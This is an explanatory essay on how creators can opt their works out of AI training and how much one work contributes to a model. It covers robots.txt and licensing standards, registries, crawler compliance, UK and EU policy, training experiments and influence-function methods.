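An ordinary robots.txt file only lets a site's owner allow or refuse crawling. With Really Simple Licensing (RSL), the owner can add a line that points to a licence file, which can permit training for free, in return for credit, or for a fee. The group behind RSL released version 1.0 in December 2025. The format doesn't collect fees, and a crawler can ignore the licence file as easily as a ban. Yahoo agreed to pay, but through a contract that its representatives negotiated with those of the collective that grew out of RSL.

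The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a common vocabulary for stating how AI may use a work. The September 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines three uses that an owner can allow or disallow: training a generative model, feeding a work into one as input, and search. An owner who wanted to refuse training but stay in search results would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If a developer finds conflicting preferences for the same work, the refusal applies. If it finds none, the preference is "unknown", whereas EU law treats silence as permission.

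The IETF working group's draft expressly does not ensure that anyone follows a preference, and the group has not agreed on it. Notes on the group's site record "strong disagreements", a failed final call for consensus and a new deadline of August 2026, which has also passed. In November, the group's chair asked members on the mailing list about another meeting in February 2027 (IETF, 2026).

EU regulators are waiting for a similar agreement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to respect robots.txt, and the European Commission wants to add a list of other opt-out methods, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. The Commission's consultation assessed seven methods and found strong disagreement, according to *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* from CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies. The Commission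 held a workshop in June 2026, but in October Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) still listed "no agreed standard" among the problems.

Project DISCO, a technology industry blog, urges the EU to support the IETF's work on a global standard rather than mandate opt-out tools. A single standard would be easier for everyone to follow, but developers have little reason to hurry, because they can train on anything without a recognised opt-out while the talks continue.

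### One photograph, reposted

Suppose a wildlife photographer puts a picture of a heron on her own website and uses its robots.txt file to block every AI crawler she can find. A travel blog posts a smaller copy without asking, and the blog's robots.txt file allows all crawlers. A developer's crawler reads the photographer's file and leaves her site, then downloads the picture from the blog.

The crawler has followed every instruction it received. She could argue that her opt-out covers the picture wherever it appears, and the developer could reply that nothing on the blog mentioned one. The EU's top court has not ruled on which is right. RSL terms on her site wouldn't help, because the blog doesn't carry them. She could have put the opt-out in the image's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file, but websites often strip metadata from uploaded images.

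A registry would let the photographer record her opt-out in one place. Spawning, a company co-founded by the musician Holly Herndon, started its Do Not Train registry in 2022. Stability AI agreed to honour it for its Stable Diffusion 3 image model, and by March 2023 the registry covered about 80 million images. The largest developers don't seem to have made the same promise. Spawning's checking tool compared web addresses, so it would match the heron photo on the photographer's site but not at its new address on the blog.

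OpenAI announced Media Manager in May 2024, a tool that would let creators identify their works and choose whether OpenAI could train on them. The company planned to have it ready by 2025, but missed that date and does not appear to have released it since.

An EU registry could do better because it would recognise the picture itself. Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry* describes the method, which uses a fingerprint called the International Standard Content Code (ISCC). Software calculates the code from the file's content, so nobody can strip it out. The photographer would calculate the code for her heron picture and record her opt-out in an entry. A developer that had downloaded the blog's copy would calculate its code, look it up and find a match, even if the blog had compressed or cropped the picture. She could change her opt-out later by editing that one entry.

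If everything works, the developer deletes the photographer's heron photo, as she wanted, but she isn't paid. The developer has thousands of other heron photos, so it would contact her only if her pictures were unusual, perhaps because she had spent ten years photographing a species that few others had. The opt-out would not affect a model that the developer had trained on the blog's copy before she registered.

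| Mechanism | What the opt-out attaches to | Would it catch the blog's copy? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | A website | No | In wide use, but voluntary in most places |
| RSL | Mainly a website | No | Version 1.0 available |
| IETF preferences | A website or file | Only if the copy keeps its label | Draft without consensus |
| Spawning's registry | A web address | No | Little support from large developers |
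| OpenAI's Media Manager | A work, as announced | Unknown | Apparently never released |
| EU registry | The content of a file | Probably | Feasibility study finished, no registry |

### The European registry

EUIPO has been preparing for a role in this for some time. Slides by Temmink (2025) show it offering technical support for combining opt-outs, for example in a federated database, which links separate databases instead of replacing them. In July 2026 the Commission published a study that found an EU registry feasible. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reports that the study proposed piloting a central search tool connected to the industry or national bodies that would register works. The Commission does not seem to have started the pilot.

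Paul Keller, who also co-edits the IETF draft, wants EUIPO to certify the registries and run the central tool. *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem* (Keller and Posth, 2026) bases its plan on CommonsDB, a pilot registry that uses the same kind of fingerprint and has more than 6.6 million entries, which shows that the technology works at a fairly large scale. But CommonsDB lists works that are out of copyright or openly licensed, so people have little reason to make false claims. A registry that could lead to payments would attract far more false claims.

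Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study* reports that the registry in the Commission's study would not determine who owns a work or include a licensing marketplace. STM, an association of academic publishers, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that the registry would be expensive and would leave open whether AI companies will comply. The objection is fair, but a registry would at least make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know about an opt-out. A lookup could also leave a record that would be useful evidence in court.

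### Who opts out?

Longpre and colleagues provide the best early measurements. They used archived copies of 14,000 web domains behind three public training datasets to track each site's rules from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, robots.txt files fully restricted about 1% of the text. By April 2024, they restricted 5% to 7%. Among the largest sources, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. Restrictions grew fastest on news sites, from 3% of their text to nearly 45%.

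The jump followed OpenAI's announcement of GPTBot in the summer of 2023, which gave site owners a specific crawler to block. C4's pages came from a crawl four years earlier, in April 2019, and changing a robots.txt file does not remove a page from copies of C4 that developers already have.

Later counts measure different things, but they agree that popular sites and publishers opt out much more than others do:

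- *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) cites research that about 25% of the top thousand websites restrict AI crawlers, compared with about 10% of the top million.
- *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that roughly 75% of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Among top retailers, fewer than 10% blocked AI crawlers.
- Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator on 7 October 2026. Only 18 of them (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 didn't mention AI crawlers at all.

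Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, but the pattern makes sense even without bias on their part. A start-up wants AI systems to read its website because the site advertises the business, while a newspaper has less reason to want this because its website is the product it sells.

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) provides the best sign that opting out can lead to payment. Several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, The Times, Bild, the Washington Post and Le Monde, blocked other AI crawlers but allowed OpenAI's, and OpenAI had licensing agreements with such publishers. The newspapers were apparently selling exceptions to a general ban. But newspapers of that size could probably have got a meeting with OpenAI without blocking crawlers, and they could also threaten to sue. There is no comparable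 evidence for photographers or bloggers.

### Do crawlers obey?

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes a controlled test in which researchers put progressively stricter robots.txt files on websites and recorded what each bot did. Under the strictest file, a total ban, a compliant bot requests only robots.txt and scores 1. A bot that reads the file once and then downloads nine pages scores 0.1.

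Bots complied less as the rules became stricter. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied more than the researchers expected, coming just behind the crawlers that marketing firms use to study search rankings, but individual bots varied widely. Creators who want to opt out fully have to rely on the strict rules, which bots were least likely to follow.

TollBit, the marketplace for website access, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% at the end of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit earns money when AI companies pay instead of scraping, so it has an interest in finding a problem. Its figure also includes requests made on a user's behalf, and some AI companies say robots.txt doesn't apply to those.

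Neither kind of measurement establishes how often developers respect opt-outs. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study that found major AI crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt, and another that found only moderate compliance, partly because some scrapers pretend to be well-known bots. This makes the companies that run the real bots look less compliant than they are. Scrapers that pretend to be ordinary browsers aren't counted, which makes overall compliance look higher than it is. Server logs also don't show what a developer does with a dataset it downloaded from someone else.

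Some website owners no longer rely on asking crawlers to stay away, and instead use a network provider, such as Cloudflare, that can refuse to send crawlers the page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) describes Cloudflare's decision in July 2025 to block AI crawlers by default as the first time a major infrastructure provider had made automated access opt-in. Pay-per-crawl depends on this kind of block, which works much better for new articles than for old ones because the old ones are already in other people's datasets.

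### What does blocking cost a publisher?

A publisher that blocks an AI crawler might also lose readers. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* estimates this loss using difference-in-differences, a method that here compares publishers that blocked at different times. For example, if visits to a site fall by 20% after it starts blocking, while visits to similar sites that don't block fall by 6%, the estimated effect of blocking is a drop of 14 percentage points.

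An early version of the paper estimated that large publishers that blocked AI bots lost 23% of all visits and 14% of visits by people. The 23% includes visits by the blocked bots, so only the 14% matters for advertising and subscriptions. That loss seems too large to come only from lost chatbot links. Cloudflare's mid-2025 figures, cited in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, show that OpenAI crawled about 1,700 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, Anthropic about 73,000, and Google's search crawler only 14. Publishers might have started blocking when their traffic was already falling, which would make blocking look more harmful than it was.

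If the estimate is even roughly right, though, it changes the bargaining. A publisher with €10 million in advertising revenue that lost 14% of its readers could lose about €1.4 million a year. It would need a licence worth more than that to come out ahead, and would start losing money before anyone offered one. Sites that stay open can lose readers too. *When Search Eats the Web* cites an estimate that Google's AI summaries reduced daily traffic to the affected Wikipedia articles by about 15%.

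Developers seem to lose little when any one site opts out. *When Search Eats the Web* cites research finding that opt-outs did not reduce AI systems' general knowledge but did hurt them in specialised fields when major publishers withdrew. A medical publisher therefore has much more bargaining power than a general news site, unless many other sites opt out at the same time as the news site.

### Opt-out or opt-in?

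Under an opt-in rule, a developer needs permission before it uses a work, and silence means no. Under an opt-out rule, silence means yes. If arranging a licence costs €100 and everyone obeys the law, the two rules lead to these results:

| Value of the work to the developer | Opt-in | Opt-out, if the owner acts | Opt-out, if the owner does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| €2, such as one ordinary photograph | Not used, no payment | Not used, no payment | Used, no payment |
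| €5,000, such as a specialist's collection | Licensed | Licensed | Used, no payment |
| €2 million, such as a newspaper archive | Licensed | Licensed | Used, no payment |

A newspaper can get paid under either an opt-in or an opt-out rule, because it has lawyers and will opt out if it has to. The owner of an ordinary photograph gets nothing under either rule, though an opt-in rule lets her keep it out of the model without doing anything. The choice of rule makes the biggest financial difference to a specialist whose collection is worth licensing but who may not know about the right to opt out under Article 4.

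Developers' main argument for opt-outs is the cost of asking permission. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues that opt-outs spare AI companies from licensing every piece of content while leaving creators in control of their works. Many online works have no named owner, and others have owners who have died or never answer email. At €1 per request, writing to the owners of a billion works would cost €1 billion before anyone received a fee. Biga adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces. He also acknowledges that easier access to data leaves less for its owners, and that no rule maximises both.

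Creators object that an opt-out rule puts the burden on the wrong people. A developer has engineers and can check a billion files automatically, while a photographer has to learn about crawlers, registries and metadata in her spare time, then look for copies she doesn't control. Wrongly including a photograph is also harder to fix than wrongly leaving one out, because a developer can add a missing photograph to its next model, but the photographer can't take hers back out of a trained one. This seems a good reason to require developers to get permission wherever an owner is easy to find, but it doesn't help much with works whose owners nobody can trace.

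### Britain drops its opt-out plan

The UK government tried to introduce a system like the EU's. In December 2024 it opened a consultation on four options: leaving the law unchanged, requiring a licence in all cases, allowing data mining with no opt-out, or allowing it with an opt-out. It preferred the last option, with transparency rules, and considered a "do not train" registry.

More than 10,000 people responded to the UK government's consultation, and just 3% supported its choice, an opt-out copyright exemption for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). This doesn't measure public opinion, because people with strong feelings are more likely to answer a consultation. But respondents raised practical objections, saying that individuals and small businesses could not possibly opt out every copy of their work on every platform,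 and that the existing tools weren't good enough.

The dispute then held up a data bill in Parliament. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026) says the two Houses sent the bill back and forth until ministers agreed to publish an economic assessment and a report by 18 March 2026. On that day the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government no longer had a preferred option. DLA Piper (2026) attributes the decision to a lack of evidence and differences between countries' laws.

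The law therefore stays as it was (Simmons & Simmons, *A masterclass in can-kicking*, 2026). British creators formally have the opt-in rule that most of them wanted, but developers can still avoid it by training abroad.

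## How much value does one work add to a model?

A single work usually adds too little for anyone to detect if it is one of millions in the training data. Together, though, those works are worth a great deal. Much of the argument about payment comes from people using "value" for four different things:

- The total value is what a developer would lose if it had none of the works.
- The average value is that total divided by the number of works.
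- The leave-one-out value is what the developer would lose if it removed one work and kept all the others.
- The replacement cost is the price of getting something equally useful, by buying a substitute or paying someone to write one.

Suppose 100 websites report the result of an election, and knowing the result makes a model €1,000 more valuable. The total value of the reports is €1,000 and the average is €10. The leave-one-out value of each report is zero, because the model would learn the result from the other 99. The replacement cost might be €50, a freelancer's fee for writing a paragraph about the election.

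### Why the last work adds so little

Few works overlap as completely as those reports, but most overlap a lot. The first thousand books teach a model grammar, common facts and how stories go. The millionth mostly repeats them. An invented formula with this shape is

*V* = €1 billion × *N* / (*N* + 10,000)

where *N* is the number of works and *V* is the value of the model.

| Works | Value of the model | Average per work | Leave-one-out value | All leave-one-out values added up |
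|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | €500 million | €50,000 | €25,000 | €250 million (50%) |
| 90,000 | €900 million | €10,000 | €1,000 | €90 million (10%) |
| 990,000 | €990 million | €1,000 | €10 | €9.9 million (1%) |

With 990,000 works, the average value per work is €1,000, but the developer loses only €10 by leaving any one of them out. If it paid each creator €10, it would spend €9.9 million and keep 99% of the value.

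That is also roughly what creators could expect if they bargained one at a time, because each can threaten to remove only €10 of the model's value. A group that could withhold all 990,000 works would have far more bargaining power. It still couldn't claim the whole €990 million, because the model would be just as worthless without chips or engineers, and the developer can't pay the full value to all three.

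Even the total value of AI depends on whose benefit counts. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), the European Parliament study that favoured a statutory licence, cites an estimate that AI was worth about $97 billion a year to American users beyond what they paid for it, while the industry's revenue was $7 billion.

### The single-book figures in *Kadrey*

Both sides in *Kadrey v. Meta* had evidence about what books are worth. The Authors Guild quotes a Meta employee who wrote that the "best resources we can think of are definitely books". In the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that a model's performance depends on the quantity and quality of its training data. But an expert for Meta found that a single book changed a model's scores on standard benchmarks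 by less than 0.06%, which Meta called no different from noise.

These claims are compatible, because the employee was talking about books as a category and the expert about one book. The expert's figure shows that one book's contribution is too small to detect, not that it is zero. Benchmark scores vary a little between training runs even when the data is the same. If that variation is about half a percentage point and a book adds a hundredth of a point, a researcher would need to train about 20,000 models with the book and 20,000 without it to detect the difference reliably.

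Meta (2025) also argued that even prompts designed to extract text recovered, on average, only one passage of about 50 tokens from each plaintiff's book. That helps Meta's case on infringement, but it is weak evidence of how much the books add to a model, since a model can learn a lot from a book without being able to reproduce it.

### Training with and without copyrighted works

Removing whole categories of work from the training data has measurable effects. Norway's culture ministry asked the National Library to gather evidence for a possible scheme to pay authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) describes 17 models that the library trained with two universities, each with 7 billion parameters. The base collection had 40 billion words and left out books and newspapers that publishers control. The extended collection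 included them and had 82 billion words, partly because the researchers also added foreign text to keep the mix of languages the same.

The researchers trained one model from scratch on each collection, for the same number of steps. They also trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on particular kinds of publishers' material. Then they tested all the models on 28 Norwegian language tasks.

| Material added | Change in average score against the base model |
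|---|---|
| All publishers' material | +6.73% |
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | +6.52% |
| Newspapers only | +6.37% |
| Nonfiction books only | +3.22% |
| Fiction only | −1.40% |

The results show the same overlap as the invented curve. Nonfiction books raised the score by 3.22% on their own, but by only 0.15 percentage points when the model also had newspapers. Newspapers added 3.30 points on top of nonfiction. Those two leave-one-out values total 3.45 points, just over half of the 6.52% gain from using both. Some of these differences may be noise, and part of the gain in the last four rows may come from the extra training, which the base model didn't get.

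If payment followed these results, novelists would owe the developer money, which is absurd. The tasks tested skills such as translation, summarising and reading comprehension. Fiction did make the model's writing more varied, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new tests that cover creative writing. In any scheme that pays by measured contribution, whoever chooses the test largely decides who gets paid.

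Publishers' material made very little difference when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English. Mistral's training data may already have included similar texts, or it may have been large enough without them. After seeing the results, some rightsholders objected to the release of the models, so the team removed about a billion words of newspapers from the base collection and trained again. The new models performed about as well as the old ones.

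The Norwegian models are small and now old, and a leading developer has far more text to train on. The same newspapers would probably add less to the general abilities of that developer's model, though they could still help it with Norwegian news and history.

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, made a similar comparison for websites that opt out of AI crawling. They used small models, with 1.5 billion parameters, and found that excluding these websites reduced specialised knowledge in fields such as biomedicine.

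A dataset's value also depends on the stage at which a developer uses it. In *Remuneration for cultural content used by AI systems*, a report for France's advisory council on copyright, Farchy and Blain (2025) conclude that removing one dataset from the main training run hardly affects performance, whereas a relevant dataset is crucial for fine-tuning. They still advise against charging different prices for the two uses, because a developer could buy data cheaply "for training" and then fine-tune on it. They would base the price on what the finished product does, with the highest rates for specialised tools that compete with human creators.

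### Does a book help a model answer questions about that book?

*Cloze Encounters* (Jia and Nagaraj, 2025) looks for a book's effect on a model where it should be easiest to find, in the model's recall of that same book. The test hides the name of a character or place in a short passage and asks the model to fill it in, with up to 100 passages per book. It covers 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books compiled to train language models.

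Books in the collection might be better known to begin with, so a simple comparison would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj got around this by using publication dates. Books3 is full of titles from the 2010s and has very few from after 2020, so a book's year strongly predicts whether it is in the collection. They assumed that the year didn't otherwise affect how well a model knew the book, once they had allowed for popularity. (That may not be quite right, since a book from 2022 had little time to attract online discussion before some of these models finished training.)

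| Model | Estimated gain in correct names from inclusion in Books3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7% |
| Llama 8B | No detectable gain |

The percentages represent small absolute gains. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 12 correct names out of 100, and a book's inclusion in Books3 added about three. The gains were larger for less popular books, probably because a model can learn about famous ones from reviews and summaries.

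Jia and Nagaraj say their results refute the claim that any single source has a negligible effect. Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects that filling in names tests memorisation, and that a model which remembers more names doesn't necessarily translate or summarise better. He is right about general ability, but users also ask chatbots about particular books, and for an obscure book the full text may be the only good source. Payment based on this kind of knowledge would favour little-known authors, whereas payment for memorised copies, as in the Munich rulings, tends to favour famous ones.

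### Models trained only on openly licensed text

A developer that can't or won't pay for copyrighted text has a free alternative. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) write in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that collections of public-domain and openly licensed text now contain hundreds of billions to trillions of words. They were both on the team that released one of these collections, the Common Pile, in June 2025.

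The team used it to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. They performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 (2023) models of the same size, which used similar amounts of computing power and weren't limited to openly licensed text. They performed much worse than Qwen3 8B, a Chinese model from 2025 that was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, compared with one or two trillion for Comma. No leading model in December 2026 seems to rely on openly licensed text alone.

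This is useful evidence about bargaining because it tests the loss of all the other copyrighted works at once. If every owner of such works refused to license them, a developer could switch to open text, so together the owners can't charge more than the developer would lose by switching. That loss looks small at the scale of Llama 2. It could be much larger for a leading model, since open collections may not have enough text and contain few recent novels or news stories. The gap between Comma and Qwen3 doesn't settle this, because Qwen3 was also trained with far more computing power.

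Avoiding copyright fees in this way also means paying nothing to the volunteers who wrote Wikipedia or answered programmers' questions online.

### What would it cost to write the training data again?

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to rewrite the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. They assumed that people would type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. At that rate, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150 to write.

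The researchers chose low figures on purpose. Their method puts the cost of producing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million. Even so, the estimated cost of the text was at least ten times the cost of training for every model they studied. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. Several datasets came to more than $10 billion. The estimated cost was more than 10% of annual revenue at eight of the ten companies they examined, including three where it was more than the entire revenue.

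These numbers show how much work AI companies got for free, but they make a poor basis for a price. DeepSeek's ratio is so high partly because it trained its model cheaply, which didn't make anyone's writing more valuable. No developer would pay $10 billion for text if it could get a nearly equivalent model from a smaller or cheaper collection. Training also doesn't use up a novel, so if ten developers each paid the $150, the novelist would receive ten times the cost of writing the book, plus whatever she earned from readers.

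Kandpal and Raffel accept that most companies couldn't pay such sums upfront, and suggest royalties as one alternative. Royalties would replace a claim based on labour with a share of revenue, but the size of that share would still have to be decided.

### Where could 15% to 35% of revenue come from?

The highest published estimate of that share is 15% to 35% for publishers, from Mather Economics. The consultancy advises news publishers on pricing, so its clients would benefit from a high figure. That is a reason to look closely at its assumptions, though the estimate may still be right.

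The main one is how much training data improves AI systems. A standard economic assumption produces numbers in this range, whether or not Mather used it. Suppose revenue grows with the amount of data according to

*R* = *k* × *N*^*b*

where *R* is revenue, *N* is the amount of data, and *k* and *b* are constants. If a developer pays for each unit of data what the last unit adds, data receives exactly the fraction *b* of revenue. A share of 15% then means that doubling the data raises revenue by 11%, and a share of 35% means that it raises revenue by 27%.

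Nobody has shown that either is true. Under the invented curve above, the same rule would give data only 1% of the total once there were 990,000 works. The experiments measure test scores, and a small improvement in a score could bring in many new customers or none. If every rival gets the same data, it doesn't give a developer an advantage over them.

The step from the data's share to the publishers' share is even weaker, because training data also includes forum posts, computer code, government documents and personal websites. If an AI company has $10 billion in revenue and 15% to 35% of it is owed for all its training data, the data's share is $1.5 billion to $3.5 billion. If publishers supplied a tenth of the data's value, they would be due $150 million to $350 million, or 1.5% to 3.5% of revenue. Publishers can reasonably argue that their text is better than average, but to justify the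 full 15% to 35%, they would need to have supplied nearly all of the data's value.

### Should payment reward old works or secure new ones?

Peukert thinks that a royalty should be just large enough to keep new works coming, and that anything above that mainly raises prices for users. He thinks the value of existing works is the wrong starting point, because paying for them now won't produce any more of them. AI systems need new material because the world changes and old data loses value. In one experiment that he cites, personalised news recommendations lost their whole advantage after a day and a half without fresh data on what a reader had clicked.

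In Peukert's economic model, a statutory licence set at this level pays creators about $2.2 billion a year. Nearly all of it covers the cost of making the extra works, which leaves them about $3 million better off. A licensing market in which both sides have equal bargaining power leaves creators $32.2 billion better off, but makes society as a whole $14.2 billion worse off. Peukert stresses that these figures are illustrations, not policy advice. Still, they explain why creators might reject the policy that ranks best in his model.

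The incentive argument needs evidence that creators produce less when AI companies use their work. Peukert describes four studies of stock-photo platforms, two of which concern training directly:

- Contributions fell by 21% on a platform that used its contributors' images for training, while they stayed stable on a comparison platform.
- Uploads to Unsplash fell by roughly 20% after it released images for commercial AI use, and the new images were less novel and varied.

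Human contributions also fell in the other two studies, when platforms introduced AI tools or accepted AI-generated images. He gives a figure for only one of these cases, a drop of about 20%.

The results are strikingly similar, but uploads can fall without people taking fewer pictures, since they may have kept them or posted them elsewhere. As Peukert acknowledges, none of the studies establishes why contributors cut back. Unsplash is an especially awkward case for the argument because most of its photographers give their pictures away. They may have cared more about being asked than about being paid, and a royalty wouldn't address that concern.

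*Expert Report of Daniel F. Spulber* (2025), written for the authors in *Kadrey*, extends the argument about market dilution. Spulber argues that buyers who can't tell a careful book from a hasty imitation become reluctant to pay much for either, which gives authors less reason to write. His evidence on books is mostly press reports and statements by writers' groups, not measured losses. The mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't depend on training on any particular author's work, since a model trained only on openly licensed text could also flood the market. Paying for training data would partly offset authors' lost sales but wouldn't reduce the number of competing books.

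There is better evidence that money encourages creative work in general. Peukert cites research showing that composers in parts of Italy wrote more and better operas after Napoleon's rule introduced copyright there. Later laws that extended copyright on existing works raised prices and led to little or no new work, which supports his distinction between old and new works.

The fairness-based reply is that people can be owed money for work they have already done. Kandpal and Raffel argue that companies which build lucrative products on other people's labour should compensate those people, whether or not the payment leads to another book. A small leave-one-out value doesn't defeat this argument, just as the singers in a choir of 100 can all deserve pay even though the choir would sound much the same without any one of them.

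Kandpal and Raffel also give the best objection to their own view, which is that a programmer who learns a technique from a blog post and earns a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of her salary. Chhabria's distinction between teaching a person and building a product applies here too, though it seems to justify some payment more clearly than any particular amount.

Under the incentive argument, the money goes to people still producing work, so an 80-year-old novelist who has stopped writing gets nothing. Under the fairness argument, she has as good a claim as anyone. But the incentive argument may still give some reason to pay her, because younger writers can see how AI companies treated her books and will expect the same for theirs.

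## What do influence functions measure, and how accurately?

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one work had been missing from the training data. The standard versions run on large language models, but their estimates often poorly match the results of actually retraining the model without the work. A newer method, MAGIC, matches those results almost perfectly in tests on small models, but it needs as much computing as several training runs for each output.

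Loss measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. If a model gives the next word a probability of *p*, its loss on that word is −log *p*, so less probable words have higher loss. Suppose a chatbot writes a paragraph about beekeeping. The developer removes one beekeeping manual from the training data, retrains the model from scratch, and measures the new model's loss on the same paragraph. If the loss has risen, the manual had made that paragraph more likely. The increase is the manual's leave-one-out value for that paragraph rather than for the whole model.

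Testing a million works this way would take a million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, replace those runs with a formula.

### The formula

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method to modern machine learning. They start from a model whose parameters give the lowest possible average loss on its training data. The formula needs three things:

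- The gradient of the work's loss, *g*(work), is a list with one number per parameter. Each number tells how fast the loss on the work would change if that parameter rose slightly. Training moves parameters in the opposite direction, so this gradient records how hard the work pushes on each one.
- The gradient of the output's loss, *g*(output), is the same kind of list for the text that the model produced.
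- The Hessian, *H*, is a square table that records how the average gradient changes as the parameters move. It measures how firmly the training data as a whole holds the parameters in place.

At the lowest point, the pushes of all *n* works cancel out. Taking one work away leaves an imbalance of *g*(work)/*n*, and the parameters move until the remaining pushes cancel again. The Hessian converts a movement of the parameters into a change in the average gradient, so its inverse, *H*⁻¹, converts the imbalance back into a movement:

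change in parameters ≈ (1/*n*) × *H*⁻¹ × *g*(work)

Multiplying that movement by the output's gradient gives the effect on the output:

change in the output's loss ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*(output) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(work)

The manual therefore has a large influence if training on it changes the same parameters as training on the paragraph would, and if other works don't strongly constrain those parameters. If thousands of other pages also explain how to calm a hive, removing the manual changes very little. A positive result means the loss would rise without the work, so the work helped produce the output. A negative result means the work made the output less likely. Developers usually split a book into many pieces for training, and the book's estimated influence is the sum of the influences of its pieces.

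### A case small enough to check

Suppose a model with one parameter is trained on the numbers 1, 2 and 6. Its loss on each number is half the squared distance from the parameter, so the parameter that minimizes the total loss is the mean, 3. At that point, the gradient for the number 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula predicts that removing 6 changes the mean by (1/3) × 1 × (−3) = −1. The actual change is −1.5, because the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5.

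The formula predicts the correct direction but underestimates the size of the change, because it uses the Hessian of the full dataset, which counts all three numbers when only two remain. In this example, the true change is always *n*/(*n* − 1) times the prediction. The true change is therefore 50% larger than predicted with three numbers, about 0.1% larger with a thousand, and practically the same with a million.

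Now suppose the output to explain is the number 5. The model's loss on it is 2, and the output's gradient is 3 − 5 = −2.

| Number removed | Predicted change in loss on 5 | True change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2.0 | +4.1 |
| 1 | −1.3 | −1.5 |

The number 6 helped because it pulled the mean towards 5, while the number 1 pulled it away. These errors would also shrink with more data, because removing one number would hardly move the mean.

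### Why neural networks are harder

The formula assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers normally stop training before reaching any of them. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so programmers add a constant to it, which is called damping. This makes the calculation possible but also shrinks the predicted movement.

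Koh and Liang got encouraging results anyway. They predicted the effect of removing each of the 100 most influential images from the training data of a small image classifier, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual effects. But the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it starting from its existing parameters rather than from scratch, which is much closer to what the formula assumes.

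Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why later results were worse. They divided the gap between the formula and real retraining into five parts:

1. Real retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula describes a small step away from the finished model.
2. Damping keeps the predicted parameters close to the old ones.
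3. Retraining an unfinished model also changes it in ways that have nothing to do with the missing example.
4. The formula assumes that effects grow in a straight line, as in the example with the mean.
5. Computers can only approximate the inverse Hessian.

The first three accounted for most of the gap. Bae and colleagues concluded that the estimates accurately approximate a different quantity, which they called the proximal Bregman response function. It describes how the finished model would change if a developer adjusted it to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to what they were. Bae and colleagues trained several networks to read handwritten digits and, for each, compared the estimates with both the original quantity and this one.

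| Network | Correlation with retraining from scratch | Correlation with the adjusted-model question |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

They removed only 20 examples per network, so the numbers in the middle column are rough, but none is good. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, also reports that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

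Bae and colleagues don't regard this as a failure, because someone looking for mislabelled data doesn't need to know what retraining would do. But a novelist seeking compensation for what her book contributed wants to compare the model with one that never saw the book. Early in training, her book might have helped the model acquire an ability that later learning built on, and an estimate based on small adjustments to the finished model could easily miss that.

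### Making it run on large models

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the matrix by repeatedly sampling training examples to estimate *H*⁻¹ × *g*(output) directly. Their software does this once per output, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each work. But accurate results can take thousands of sampling steps, and each step requires at least as much computation as a gradient. Before 2023, the largest models that researchers had studied this way had about 300 million parameters.

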